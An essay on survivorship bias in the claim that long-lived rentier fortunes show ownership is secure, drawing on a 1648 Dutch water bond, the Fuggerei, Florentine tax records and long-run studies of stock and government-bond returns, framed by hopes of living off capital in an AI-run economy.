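# Survivorship bias in the argument that long-lived rentier fortunes show ownership is secure

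## Old fortunes as evidence that ownership is safe

Some families, lenders and charitable endowments have lived for centuries on rent, interest or dividends, while other people farm the land, manage the firms or govern the states that pay them. Historians call such owners rentiers or, less pejoratively, passive owners. People often cite these long-lived fortunes as evidence that property is secure even when its owner has no power to defend it. The usual objection is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be observed. An estate that a revolution broke up in 1790 has no owner today to cite, so the surviving estates may be weak evidence of how estates in general fared.

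The question has come up again because many people now hope to live off capital once AI does the work. *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that humanity's stake in such an economy would depend on today's property rights surviving. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs that owned property would have reason to leave those rights alone.

### A bond, an almshouse and a city's surnames

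In 1648 Niclaes de Meijer, a canon of a church in Utrecht, paid 1,000 guilders to a Dutch water board that needed money for piers on a bend of the river Lek. The board promised to pay 50 guilders a year forever to him or whoever held the document after him. Yale bought the bond at auction in 2003. According to Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst's *Infinity has a price*, a Yale curator took its payment record to the board's successor in the Netherlands in 2015 and collected twelve years of interest. The bond was still paying 367 years after it was issued, and it required very little work from its owner.

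Twelve years of interest on the bond came to 132 euros, because the interest rate was halved in the seventeenth century and inflation eroded the value of the payments. The bond is also unusual, since only about five like it survive from the Dutch Golden Age. The New York Stock Exchange owns an older one, from 1624. According to The E-Sylum's *Perpetual Dutch Bond's 400th Birthday* (2024), the same water board sold more than 50 bonds that year, and the Exchange's is the only one left. It is unclear what happened to the others. The board may have bought some back at full price, and some may have been burned with a dead owner's other papers.

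The Fuggerei in Augsburg is also a survivor, but it is an endowment. Jakob Fugger, the richest merchant of his time, founded it in 1521 to house the city's poor. Laage (2025), in *Germany's oldest social housing complex has the lowest rents*, reports that residents still pay 88 cents a year in rent. The Fugger Foundations' *Brief history of the Fuggerei* explains how it lasted. The money was first held in the family firm, where the bankruptcy of a state could have wiped out the interest. In 1660 the foundations moved all of it into landed estates, whose forests have provided a steady income for the past 200 years. When Augsburg lost its status as a free imperial city in 1806 and passed to Bavaria, the foundations kept their independent administration only by negotiating well. They nearly lost it again under the Nazis.

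This is the survivor's own account, and it credits foresight and skill, perhaps rightly. But an endowment that negotiated just as well and lost has no website on which to publish its account. The Fuggerei's survival also now helps fund it, because visitors come to see a place that still exists. The Fugger Foundations' *Economic basis* puts entrance fees at 20 percent of present income.

The most ambitious evidence comes from Florence, where a tax survey in 1427 covered about 10,000 families with some 1,900 surnames. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) matched those surnames to the city's tax records for 2011. They call the modern bearers "pseudo-descendants" because a shared surname makes kinship more likely but doesn't prove it. People whose surnames ranked at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 had 12 percent more real wealth in 2011 than those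 whose surnames ranked at the 10th. For earnings, the same comparison shows a 5 percent gap.

It is remarkable that six centuries have not erased the difference, but the study is weaker evidence about keeping property than it sounds. The elasticity for wealth, the percentage change in a descendant's wealth that goes with a 1 percent change in the ancestor's, is between 0.02 and 0.03. An ancestor ten times as rich therefore predicts a descendant only 5 to 7 percent richer. If the families had kept their relative holdings since 1427, the elasticity would be close to one. False matches between unrelated people pull the estimate down, but it rises only slightly when Barone and Mocetti give more weight to rare or typically Florentine surnames, where false matches should be fewer.

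Families may have handed down professions and connections rather than property, which they could do even after losing all their land. The rich of 1427 were often guild members, bankers and lawyers, who worked for their wealth. Barone and Mocetti find that surnames common among the lawyers, bankers and goldsmiths of that year are still somewhat over-represented in those trades.

Only about 800 of the 1,900 surnames could be matched. Some 400 more would have matched if privacy rules had not hidden surnames with five or fewer taxpayers, but around 700 have vanished from the city's tax rolls. Barone and Mocetti find that the surviving surnames had higher average earnings in 1427 than the vanished ones, though average wealth did not differ significantly. As a worst case, they assume that ancestry had no effect among the missing families, which lowers the wealth elasticity to 0.010. This is half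 the original estimate or less but still above zero, so survivorship does not explain the whole result. They also note in a footnote that Florence had no revolution in those centuries that overturned its entire social hierarchy, which makes it a poor case for testing whether ownership survives one.

### The argument and its missing step

People rarely set the argument out in full. More often it appears as a passing remark, like the one a reader left under the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*: "The heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average." Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

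1. These owners had no role in running what they owned.
2. They kept their property for centuries, through wars and changes of regime.
3. So title does not depend on the owner's being useful or powerful.
4. So future passive owners can expect to keep their property too.

Title here means the legally recognised right to an asset or to a stream of payments.

The step from statement 2 to statement 3 is weak because statement 2 selects owners by their success. Concluding what title depends on requires knowing how many equally idle and powerless owners started out alongside the successful ones, and how many of them lost everything. Another reader of the same essay put it more briefly: "you notice the royals who made it not the royals who didn't." Someone else pointed out that the answer depends heavily on who is counted, since England had 168 peers in 1707 and Europe had perhaps three or four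 million nobles in that century. One commenter wanted a pie chart of what happened to aristocrats during the industrial revolution.

The pie chart is the right evidence to look for, but it requires a cohort, which is a complete list of owners that a historian fixes at a starting date and follows whatever happens to them. The Florentine survey of 1427 comes close, except that the modern records show who bears a name, not who kept an estate. Five surviving Dutch bonds are not a cohort because they leave out the bonds that didn't survive.

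The water bond shows most clearly how badly hindsight can mislead. In 1648 it paid 5 percent, about the same as Dutch government securities, and Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst infer that investors thought the two equally safe. In 1810, after France had annexed the Netherlands, the state defaulted on its debts while the water board went on paying in full. Nobody buying in 1648 could have known which of the two would keep paying. Anyone who now cites the water bond as proof that lenders get paid, and leaves out the government bonds, is selecting evidence by its outcome.

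The word "powerful" in Statement 3 is also ambiguous. De Meijer had almost no power himself, but his debtor, the water board, had plenty. It could levy taxes and, in an emergency, call citizens into "dike armies". Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst credit the taxing power with getting the bondholders paid. An owner's legal right needs a protector, meaning a ruler, state, class or foreign power with the means and the motive to enforce it. Old fortunes may well show that an owner can do without power of his own, but it would take much more evidence to show that he can do without a protector.

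Even statement 1 fits the examples only loosely. The bondholder was passive, but the Florentine bankers were not, and the Fugger foundations employ staff who look after forests and sell tickets.

### Title, value and control

"They kept their property" can mean that the owners kept legal title, that the property kept its real value (what it will buy), or that the owners kept control over how other people use it. Owners keep one of these and lose another more often than the argument implies.

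Yale's title to the water bond is fully valid, but the bond has lost almost all its value. A claim that once brought in 50 guilders a year now brings in about 11 euros. Bondholders never had any control, since the board decided which dike to mend. Economists would say that most of the claim has been "inflated away", meaning that the debtor pays a fixed sum in full after the money has lost most of its purchasing power. The halving of the interest rate is harder to classify. It was ordinary refinancing if the board offered to repay the 1,000 guilders as an alternative, but a partial default if the board gave de Meijer or his successors no choice.

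Seventeenth-century lenders knew about the danger. A clause in the 1624 bond, reprinted in The E-Sylum, fixes the value of the stiver, a small Dutch coin, at that of "those minted before this date". This was apparently meant to protect lenders if the government put less silver in its coins. Even so, the bond now pays less than 14 euros a year on a loan of 1,200 guilders.

The Fuggerei shows the same process from the landlord's side. A contract with the city exempted it from tax as long as the yearly rent stayed at or below one Rhenish guilder, which according to the Library of Congress (2021) was a week's wage at the time. The rent is now 88 cents a year. Fugger meant the rent to be low, but a landlord who had to live on it could not have survived. The foundations survived because their wealth was in land and timber, whose prices rise with everything else. In 1806 they nearly lost control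 of their own administration, not their rent or timber.

Expropriation is any taking of property by a state or other power for less than its value. A state that seizes a field outright takes title, value and control together, but an owner who is partly compensated may receive a third of the money, or bonds that inflation then makes worthless. A historian who counts only titles will miss much of this. People who plan to live off capital depend on its value, and they can't live on 11 euros a year even if their title to it is perfect.

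The argument depends on owners keeping their fortunes, and a bond can survive without that. The water bond changed hands, and its present owner bought it as a historical document. Albert Andriesse, the Dutch-American banker who gave the 1624 bond to the New York Stock Exchange in 1938, had bought it at auction as a curio. Two years after the gift, he and his family fled the Netherlands to escape the Nazis, while the bond remained safe in New York throughout the occupation.

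### Eighteen fortunes

A made-up case shows exactly what is missing. Suppose a historian finds eighteen passive fortunes that have lasted 200 years. Let *h* be the yearly loss rate, the chance that an owner who holds title at the start of a year loses it during that year, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for every owner in every year. A starting group of *N* owners then leaves, on average,

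*N* × (1 − *h*)²⁰⁰

owners after two centuries. The historian knows that the result is about 18. She does not know *N* and she does not know *h*, and one equation will not give her both.

| Owners at the start | Yearly loss rate | Expected survivors after 200 years | Chance of keeping title for another 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 17.6 | 36% |
| 133 | 1% | 17.8 | 61% |
| 18 | 0% | 18 | 100% |

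In one of these histories about 980 owners lost their property, and in another nobody did, but the historian finds the same eighteen families in both. Studying their thrift, marriages and lawyers can't tell her which history she is in. She needs the old list of owners to find out.

If 2 percent of owners lose their capital each year, nearly two in three will lose it over fifty years, roughly the time a young person might hope to live off it. The rate does not feel dangerous to owners because, in an average year, 49 out of 50 keep what they have.

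The eighteen surviving fortunes are still evidence against very high steady loss rates, unless the original group was enormous. For eighteen to remain after two centuries, a steady loss rate of 5 percent a year would require more than half a million starting fortunes, and 10 percent would require about 25 billion. But we can't use the survivors to distinguish a 2 percent loss rate from zero, and most of what a future passive owner would like to know concerns rates in that range.

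To judge how safe ownership was, a historian needs to know how each owner's holding ended as well as how many owners there were at the start. The water board sold a little over 50 bonds in 1624, and one is left after 400 years, a disappearance rate of about 1 percent a year. The rate at which lenders lost their money could be anywhere from zero, if the board redeemed the others at full price, to about 1 percent, if every missing bond was a loss to its holder.

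### The stronger claim

Survivorship bias is a reason to withhold a conclusion about whether ownership is secure. By itself, it doesn't show that any owners lost their fortunes, which would require records of those losses. Critics of the old-fortunes argument usually go further and claim that owners who lost their protectors usually lost their property as well, to expropriation or inflation.

That is a claim about how often something happened, and it could easily be false. But if a historian decides who had a protector by looking at who kept their land, every owner who lost land will count as unprotected, and the claim can't fail. The historian has to identify protectors using evidence from before the outcome, and then check how often owners with secure protectors lost their property. If they lost it just as often, the loss of a protector doesn't explain the loss of property.

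Old fortunes give mixed evidence about whether ownership is safe. In 1810 the French empire absorbed the Dutch state, and a default on Dutch state debts followed. In 1806 Bavaria absorbed the free city that had granted the Fuggerei its tax exemption, but the Fuggerei kept its forests and its administration. Two cases can't show what usually happens. That requires whole groups of shareholders, creditors, monasteries or landlords, listed before anyone knew how they would fare.

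## Stock markets in the twentieth century

Shareholders are the easiest of these groups to follow. A railway shareholder is about as passive as an owner can be, since managers run the trains and the shareholder just collects the dividends. Exchanges published their prices, so a historian can work out how shareholders fared without knowing who they were. Economists who study share returns have also worked out how survival distorts a record, because for a long time most of their evidence came from one market that had survived.

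The American stock market survived the twentieth century, and its shares earned about 6 percent a year above inflation. Their lead over safe government debt, known as the equity premium, was so large that standard theory could not explain it. One suggested explanation was that the premium was largely a result of survivorship bias, because the usual averages left out markets that had failed, such as St Petersburg, where an investor could also have bought shares in 1900.

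### Why the riskiest survivors look best

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, worked out what happens to average returns when only survivors remain in the record. An invented example with 200 stock markets illustrates their argument. Each market starts at an index of 100 and has an expected gain of zero. Half of them rise or fall by 10 percent with equal chance, and the other half rise or fall by 60 percent with equal chance. Any market whose index drops below 50 closes permanently, and later databases leave it out.

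All 100 calm markets survive, half at 110 and half at 90, so the records correctly show an average gain of zero. The 50 wild markets that fell to 40 have closed, and the 50 that remain all stand at 160. Wild markets therefore stayed in the database only if they rose, while calm markets stayed in even if they fell. A historian who has only the surviving records will conclude that calm markets return nothing and wild ones return 60 percent, and may wrongly explain the difference as what investors demand for bearing risk.

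The same thing happens when prices move a little every day. Let σ be a market's volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) and let *x* be the natural logarithm of its price divided by the price at which it would close. If the logarithm of the price wanders with no tendency to rise or fall, then in markets that go on to survive for a very long time it appears to grow by about

σ²/*x*

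a year. A market with 20 percent volatility that starts at twice the closing price seems to grow by almost 6 percent a year. With 10 percent volatility the figure is 1.4 percent.

The effect fades as the price rises further above the level at which the market would close. At ten times that level, the apparent growth of the more volatile market is down to 1.7 percent. Brown and his co-authors therefore expect a surviving market to show higher returns early in its history than late. Investors in the surviving markets did earn those gains, but they could not have expected them beforehand.

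### Thirty-nine markets

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, tried to include the missing markets by collecting inflation-adjusted share-price indices for 39 countries, covering 1921 to 1996. American prices grew by 4.3 percent a year, the fastest of all, while the median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies capital by about 23 and the median rate by 1.8. An earlier version, Goetzmann and Jorion's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), gave rates of about 5 percent and 1.5 percent, so both fell before publication but the gap stayed at roughly 3.5 percentage points.

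Chambers, Dimson and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Run Asset Returns*, a survey of the field, that these figures leave out dividends. The figures therefore understate what investors earned, but price growth is close to the right measure for rentiers who live on their dividends, because they have spent that income and only rising prices can keep their capital intact. In the median market outside the United States, their capital would have grown slightly in real terms, and in half of those markets the result was worse.

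Markets that stopped trading are hard to account for. When an exchange closed and later reopened, as Germany's did, Jorion and Goetzmann joined the data from before and after the closure, according to Białkowski and Ronn's *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (2014). If they could trace the fall in value, they spread it evenly over the gap. When a series ended permanently, they recorded a 75 percent loss in its last month.

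In 1997 they had used a milder assumption, that failed markets lost half their value. A summary published that year by the NBER, the American research body that issued the working paper, gives three versions of a world index for 1921 to 1995. The index rises 5.35 percent a year if each market is counted only since its last interruption. It rises 4.86 percent if the records are joined across temporary closures but markets that closed permanently are left out, and 4.74 percent if those markets are included at half their value. Most of the reduction therefore comes from including the bad years of markets that recovered, and only about a tenth of a point comes from the markets that closed permanently.

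Chambers and his co-authors call the same problem easy-data bias. In 2002 the standard histories of share returns began at the end of 1918 for Britain, in 1947 for the Netherlands, in 1952 for Germany and in 1971 for Japan. A German history that starts in 1952 leaves out hyperinflation and two lost wars. Across sixteen countries, returns over the periods the standard histories covered averaged three percentage points a year more than returns since 1900.

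Individual companies can be missing from a record in the same way. A well-known data series on early American shares omitted the Second Bank of the United States. The bank made up almost 30 percent of the market at its peak, and its shares then fell from $120 to $1.50.

Białkowski and Ronn think that Jorion and Goetzmann still understate investors' losses. They would record a 100 percent loss for Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, and also for Germany from 1933, Austria from 1938 and France from 1940, because, they argue, a regime able to strip some people of all their rights can do the same to anyone. For the last three countries, this seems to overstate what most shareholders lost, and Białkowski and Ronn themselves call it an upper bound. But their objection exposes a weakness in the method, because an index tracks the market but not what happens to individual owners. Germany's market counts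 as a survivor, and its exchanges stayed open through the 1930s, but the Nazi state was robbing Jewish shareholders in those years, and they lost everything.

### Russia and China

Taylor (2018), in *The Russian Stock Market Before the Revolution*, traced about 425 companies that traded in St Petersburg between 1865 and 1917. He estimates that their shares returned 6.31 percent a year from 1870 to 1914, including dividends, which was about the same as American shares. An investor comparing the two countries on the eve of the First World War could not have told from more than forty years of returns which market would be gone by 1918.

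The Russian stock exchange closed in August 1914, reopened briefly in 1917 and then stayed shut for 75 years. The *Decree on Confiscation of Capital Stock of Private Banks* (1918), issued by the new government, Sovnarkom, and signed by Lenin as its head, annulled all bank shares and stopped all dividends. Holders had two weeks to hand over their shares or report where the shares were, and those who did neither would lose all their other property as well. Anyone who sold bank shares faced three years in prison.

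Finance made up 38 percent of the value of the larger Russian companies in 1913, by Taylor's count, so this decree alone wiped out a large part of the market. According to the news site The Insider, the Bolsheviks took the other industries at different times. They also repudiated the old government's bonds. Some Russian shares went on trading in Paris and Berlin into the 1920s. Buyers were presumably betting on the fall of the Bolsheviks or on a settlement.

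In China the loss was more drawn out. The Shanghai exchange closed in December 1941, when Japanese forces arrived. Trading resumed in 1946 and ended in 1949, and Communist troops took the city in May of that year. The present exchange opened in December 1990, and holders of the old shares have no claim on it. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets* reports that investors received no compensation when Communists took over in Russia, China and Eastern Europe. This is slightly overstated for China, which from 1956 paid the former owners of some private firms 5 percent a year on an official valuation for about a decade.

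Falling prices gave shareholders some warning, but not a clear one. Markets that were about to disappear fell by 27 percent in the year before the break, and markets that later recovered fell by 16 percent, according to the NBER summary of Goetzmann and Jorion's data. A shareholder who had just lost a fifth of his money could not have known whether his market would disappear or recover.

### How much failure the American lead requires

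A simple calculation shows how far survival could account for the gap between America and the rest. Suppose that a market either lasts *T* years or fails and leaves its shareholders nothing, and let *S* be the chance that it lasts. Somebody puts a dollar into every market at the start, and after *T* years the average result, failures included, is *W* dollars. The failed markets contain none of this money, so the average dollar in a surviving market must have grown to *W*/*S*. Compared with the whole group, survivors therefore show extra growth of about

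−ln(*S*)/*T*

a year. This is the most that survival can add to the survivors' average result. If the failed markets paid something back, the survivors would hold a smaller share of the total and the difference would shrink.

| Chance of surviving 75 years | Extra yearly growth among survivors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 points |
| 75% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 1.8 points |
| 7% | 3.5 points |

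Even if half of all markets had failed within 75 years, counting only the survivors would raise the average return by less than one percentage point a year. For this bias to explain the whole American lead of 3.5 points, about 93 of every 100 markets would have had to fail in that time, and far fewer did.

The calculation is only an illustration. The median of 0.8 percent comes largely from markets that also survived, so it does not measure the whole group's return. The formula also describes the average survivor, while the United States was the best of 39 markets and would have beaten the average by a wide margin even if none had failed. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who compile the most widely used database of long-run returns, call the error of relying on such a successful market "success bias". In their chapter of the CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Financial Market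 History* (2016), they judge it more serious than survivorship bias.

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, make this reply to Brown and his co-authors in general form. They derive how the size of the bias relates to a market's chance of survival, and conclude that a large bias would require markets to fail far more often than they seem to have done. The wandering market described earlier has the same problem. If its volatility is 20 percent and it closes when the price falls to half its starting level, the survivors perform very well, but fewer than a third of such markets would last 75 years.

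Li and Xu's reply seems right about the equity premium. It is less reassuring about rare disasters, because two world wars and a handful of revolutions did nearly all the damage. Each of them hit several markets at once, so the 39 countries provide far fewer than 39 independent trials. Białkowski and Ronn point out that the United States has also faced a risk of nuclear destruction since 1949. If that risk was substantial, the absence of an American failure in the data is partly luck, and we cannot tell how large a part luck played by counting failures in other countries.

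### Judging one survivor

A shareholder in Zurich may care only about how far to trust the Swiss record, given that Switzerland's market survived and Russia's did not. The usual correction subtracts from the Swiss figure the amount by which surviving markets beat the average of all markets. Stambaugh (2011) shows in *Inference About Survivors* that this can subtract too much.

Stambaugh simulated investments that drop out if they return less than −10 percent over ten years. He treated every true expected return between −20 and 20 percent a year as equally likely. Among investments whose true expected return was 5 percent, the survivors' observed returns averaged 6.3 percent, which is the familiar survivorship bias. He then looked at survivors whose observed return was 5 percent. Their true expected return also averaged 5 percent, so no correction was needed. The record already shows that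 the investment stayed above the threshold, so learning that it survived adds no information.

The failure of other investments matters only if they have something in common with the survivor. In another simulation, Stambaugh modeled two investments, of which only the better performer survived. When their true returns were unrelated, the best estimate for a survivor with an observed return of 5 percent was again 5 percent. When both had the same true return, the best estimate fell to 2.3 percent, because the survivor had probably done better by luck.

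Stambaugh thinks it is reasonable to assume that the stock markets of developed countries have a fair amount in common, since tastes and technology are similar and capital can move across borders. The Swiss shareholder should therefore discount the Swiss record somewhat, but by less than the full difference in returns between the surviving markets and all markets. In 2026 Marsh told Investment Officer, a financial publication, that he expects American returns over the next twenty years to be broadly in line with those elsewhere.

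Only someone with a particular record to look at can be this lenient. A person who does not yet know whether his market will turn out like Switzerland's or Russia's has to judge by the whole group of markets.

### What the shareholders of 1900 kept

Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's database is close to a cohort. It starts on the first day of 1900 and covers 23 markets, which then held 98.3 percent of the value of the world's listed shares. They chose the countries much later, based on which had data, but the missing 1.7 percent is too small to change the result much.

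All 23 exchanges closed at some point, usually in wartime. When trading resumed, shareholders still had a claim in all of them except Russia's and China's. Two losses among 23 markets in 116 years is an average of less than a tenth of a percent a year. Russia made up 6.1 percent of world share value in 1900 and China much less, so an investor who bought shares in every market that year, in proportion to its value, would have kept title in markets that accounted for more than nine-tenths of his money.

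Some owners had less secure title than this. Besides the people whom the Nazis robbed, many shareholders lost their shares when governments nationalised industries. Railways made up almost half of the British market in 1900. In 1948 the state took them over and gave the shareholders government-guaranteed stock, a fixed claim whose real value inflation then reduced. Russia also wiped out some shareholders a second time, in 2022. Investment Officer lists that year as another total loss, though the loss fell on foreigners, who could no longer sell, while Russians went on trading.

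In all 21 continuous markets, shares beat inflation between 1900 and 2015, typically by 3 to 6 percent a year. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, extend the series to the end of 2025 and find that shares did better than bonds or short-term government bills in all 21. A dollar in American shares grew to $3,296 after inflation. But these totals assume that the owner reinvested every dividend for more than a century, and rentiers spend at least some of their dividends.

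The more volatile markets did not have higher returns. Portugal, Germany and Austria had the most volatile share prices, and Austria had the lowest return of all. Brown and his co-authors predict the opposite pattern for a record that leaves out failed markets. The difference is probably because Dimson, Marsh and Staunton included markets that nearly failed, but it could also be because the volatile countries had worse prospects.

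Long-run average returns hide losses that would have ruined someone who needed the money. Morningstar (2020) gives the real return on German shares as −90.8 percent in 1948 and +154.6 percent in 1949. An owner who held them through both years had 23 percent of the original real value left. Dimson and his co-authors report that shares have lost more than 70 percent of their real value several times since 1900.

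The best evidence for an owner with an ordinary lifespan comes from *Stocks for the Long Run* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021). They gathered returns from 39 developed countries, starting in 1841 and totalling about 2,700 years, and included periods of war, hyperinflation and exchange closure. To avoid selecting countries because they later succeeded, they admitted each one by measures of development that an investor could plausibly have known at the time. They then used these returns to simulate thousands of 30-year histories.

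In 12.1 percent of cases, the investor ended with less purchasing power than at the start. American data alone would have put that risk at 1.2 percent. The worst 5 percent of investors ended with 47 cents or less for each dollar, and the worst 1 percent with 14 cents or less. Shareholders can lose purchasing power in a rich country at peace, as they did in Japan. It had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and over the next thirty years its shareholders still owned their shares but lost 21 percent of their investment in real terms.

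## Lenders to governments since 1815

Lenders to governments are promised fixed sums on fixed dates, while shareholders depend on what a business earns. For two centuries, cautious families and charities preferred government debt because it seemed safer. How these lenders lost money depended largely on the currency of the debt. Peru owed its London bondholders pounds, which it could not print, so when it ran short it had to default openly. The British government could print pounds, at least in wartime, when it suspended the gold standard, so it could inflate its debts away instead.

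### Two centuries of foreign bonds

Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, in *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (2019), collected 266,000 monthly prices for 1,552 government bonds traded in London or New York between 1815 and 2016. The bonds came from 91 countries and were all payable in pounds or dollars. They then traced which interest payments each government missed, and what creditors received when it replaced its old debt with new.

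About seventy of the 91 countries defaulted at least once, and more than 40 percent of the bonds by value were in default in the 1830s, in the 1870s and after the Great Depression. Even with every default and war included, an investor who held all the bonds in proportion to the amounts issued would have earned an average of 6.85 percent a year above inflation, about four percentage points more than on British or American government bonds.

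High interest offset lenders' losses from default. Suppose a lender splits £1,000 equally among twenty risky governments that pay 6 percent, at a time when a safe bond pays 3. The risky bonds bring in an extra £30 a year. If one government repudiates its debt, he loses £50, which the extra interest replaces in twenty months. He earns more than the safe bond would pay unless total losses come more often than once every twenty months, and in two centuries governments fully repudiated foreign debts only about ten times. According to Meyer and colleagues, interest supplied about 70 percent of the return before inflation.

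The 6.85 percent figure is a simple average of yearly returns, and it overstates what a long-term owner accumulates. A bond that halves in price one year and doubles the next has an average return of 25 percent a year, but its owner has gained nothing. The world portfolio grew at a compound rate of 5.78 percent a year.

Like the long-run figures for shares, this figure assumes that the owner reinvested all his income. Excluding interest, the portfolio grew by about 1.6 percent a year before inflation, which averaged about 1.3 percent. A lender who held bonds from every country and spent all the interest would therefore have seen the real value of his capital grow only slightly. Shareholders who spent their dividends did slightly better in the median market outside the United States.

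Some bad lending is missing from the database that Meyer and her co-authors use, which leaves out 1974 to 1994, when governments borrowed mainly from banks. Prices for those bank loans show that lenders lost about 19 percent a year in real terms from 1986 to 1989, then gained more than 30 percent a year from 1990 to 1993. The database also omits the bond that the Confederate States of America sold in London in 1863, because only about a dozen prices for it exist. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution voided that debt after the Civil War. Bonds that fail early tend to leave few prices, so this omission is a small case of survivorship bias.

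Meyer and her co-authors tested whether such gaps matter by recalculating the return for fifteen countries with more than a century of prices each. It came to 6.34 percent, half a percentage point lower than for the whole group. The fifteen include Russia and China, whose bonds went on trading for decades after both countries repudiated them, so the sample was not limited to reliable payers. Survivorship bias therefore seems to explain little of the high return.

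### What a default costs

Economists call a creditor's loss in a debt restructuring a haircut:

haircut = 1 − (present value of the new debt ÷ present value of the old debt)

Present value is what future payments are worth today at the market rate of interest. Suppose a government owes £100 now and instead hands over a bond that pays £4 a year for twenty years and then £100. At a market rate of 8 percent, this bond is worth about £61, so the haircut is 39 percent, although the government still owes £100. About half of all restructurings since 1815 postponed payment without reducing the sum owed.

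Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, count 327 restructurings with private foreign lenders since 1815, with an average haircut of 42 percent. But a government often needs several attempts to get out of default, so they also group the restructurings into 205 default spells and calculate the total loss in each. Two successive deals that each cut the whole outstanding debt by 30 percent leave creditors with 49 percent of what they were owed. Brazil restructured six times during the crisis that began in the 1980s, and although no single deal took more than 29 percent, its creditors lost 46.6 percent in total. The average loss across all 205 spells is 46 percent, and it has hardly changed in two centuries.

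A haircut of this size doesn't necessarily ruin a patient creditor. Meyer and her co-authors tracked prices and interest through 92 defaults. An investor who bought two years before a default had, on average, recovered his money about four years after it. In the worst quarter of cases he still had a loss after six years, and some of those defaults lasted for decades.

Creditors lost everything in only about 3 percent of cases. Graf von Luckner and colleagues list seventeen defaults in which creditors lost 95 percent or more, and nearly all of them followed a war, a revolution, a foreign intervention or the break-up of a state. Mexico's default of 1865 is typical. French troops had installed Maximilian, an Austrian archduke, as emperor, and he borrowed abroad. The restored republic declared his debts void. Lenders to the Ottoman Empire, to China before Mao and to Cuba before Castro also lost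 all or nearly all their money.

This list, like a list of old fortunes, selects cases by their outcome. A fairer test is to compare all the restructurings that involved political upheaval with all those that did not. Haircuts averaged about 60 percent in defaults that involved a war, a revolution or the break-up of a state, and about 40 percent in the others. Upheaval made losses much worse, but the average creditor still kept about two-fifths of his claim.

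Considered alone, revolutions are associated with haircuts about 19 percentage points higher. The difference shrinks to 6.5 points when Graf von Luckner and her co-authors control for factors including the debtor's income, the size of its debts and the length of the default. The smaller figure probably understates the effect, because revolutions are one reason defaults last a long time.

These averages cover only lenders whose debtor had already defaulted. Across all the bonds, Meyer and her co-authors put the average loss from haircuts at 1.2 percent a year between 1815 and 1973. An investor earning 5 or 6 percent on bonds from fifty countries can tolerate that loss.

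### The holder of Russian bonds

Many French families held bonds from one country. French banks had sold them Russian government bonds as a safe investment, and in February 1918 the Bolsheviks annulled the foreign loans of every previous Russian government. The debt came to nearly $24 billion in the money of 2020, the largest loss on Graf von Luckner's list. Moscow settled with British bondholders in 1986 and with French ones in 1997, but the two settlements covered less than 7 percent of the debt. By then most of the original lenders were dead. (Russian shareholders had lost their property in the same months.)

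Russian bonds show how badly an average return can mislead a passive owner. Between 1820 and 1973, their real return averaged 4.4 percent a year, but the compound return was only 0.1 percent a year. An owner who reinvested every coupon over that period would have ended with barely more than he started with, and one who spent his coupons would have ended with almost nothing.

Returns also depended heavily on when the owner bought. In 1989 the economic historians Peter Lindert and Peter Morton calculated what lenders earned if they bought foreign bonds at issue and kept them to the end. Meyer and her co-authors reworked the data and found that half of the 44 Russian bonds had returned at least 2.3 percent a year before inflation, presumably because their owners collected decades of interest before 1918. The worst returned −94 percent a year, which is possible only if it was issued shortly before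 payments stopped.

Spreading the risk over a few countries helped lenders less than one might expect. In Lindert and Morton's data, the bonds of nine national governments returned an average of 3.6 percent a year before inflation. Without Russia and Turkey the average would have been 5.1 percent, so heavy losses on two of the nine borrowers lowered lenders' average return by 1.5 percentage points a year for more than a century.

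The same contrast appears over ten-year holding periods. The world portfolio gained at least 59 percent after inflation in three-quarters of these periods, while nearly one in five portfolios holding a single country's bonds lost money. Both kinds of lender only collected interest and had the same legal rights, but they differed in how many governments owed them money.

### Britain and America at war

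Domestic lenders could not protect themselves in this way if all their bonds were in their own government's currency. In *Are Government Bonds Safe in Times of War and Pandemic?*, Jiang, Lustig and colleagues (2026) calculated returns on all marketable British government debt since 1729 and American government debt since 1790. They looked at each country's major wars and at the Covid-19 pandemic, which raised public spending much as the wars did. By the fourth year, bondholders had lost an average of 14 percent in real terms.

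Prices rose by about 20 percent in those four years, while the bonds returned about 5 percent in nominal terms, including interest. Bondholders therefore lost purchasing power without either government missing a payment.

Inflation hurts lenders mainly when they don't expect it. A lender who wants to earn 3 percent after inflation and expects prices to rise 5 percent a year will ask for about 8 percent. But someone who bought a 3 percent bond before the war can't renegotiate it. If prices then rise 5 percent a year, he loses about 2 percent of his purchasing power every year, even if he saves all the interest.

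New lenders ought to be better off, because they can see the inflation and demand higher interest. Governments prevent this through financial repression, which means keeping their own borrowing cheap by getting the central bank to buy their debt or by limiting what else savers and banks can do with their money. Interest rates normally rise with inflation, but Jiang and colleagues found that in wartime the rates on government bonds fell while inflation was rising, which they regard as the mark of financial repression.

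During the American Civil War, Congress required nationally chartered banks to back their banknotes with Treasury bonds, and it taxed the notes of rival banks. In the First World War, Britain charged extra income tax on securities other than its own, and companies needed the Treasury's permission to issue new ones. The Bank of England also bought large amounts of government debt and listed it in its accounts as "Other Securities". From 1942 the US Federal Reserve held the interest rate on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 percent by buying as many as necessary, while price controls hid some of the inflation. The Federal Reserve stopped holding the rate down in 1951.

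An average loss of 14 percent is far from ruinous, but losses around the First World War were much larger. Between 1913 and 1920 the real value of a portfolio of British government bonds fell by 61 percent, and that of an American one by 45 percent. These figures include reinvested interest, so bondholders who spent their interest lost even more. In both countries the losses wiped out all of bondholders' gains since 1870. Large losses have also occurred without a world war. From 2019 to 2023 British bonds lost 32 percent and American bonds 17 percent.

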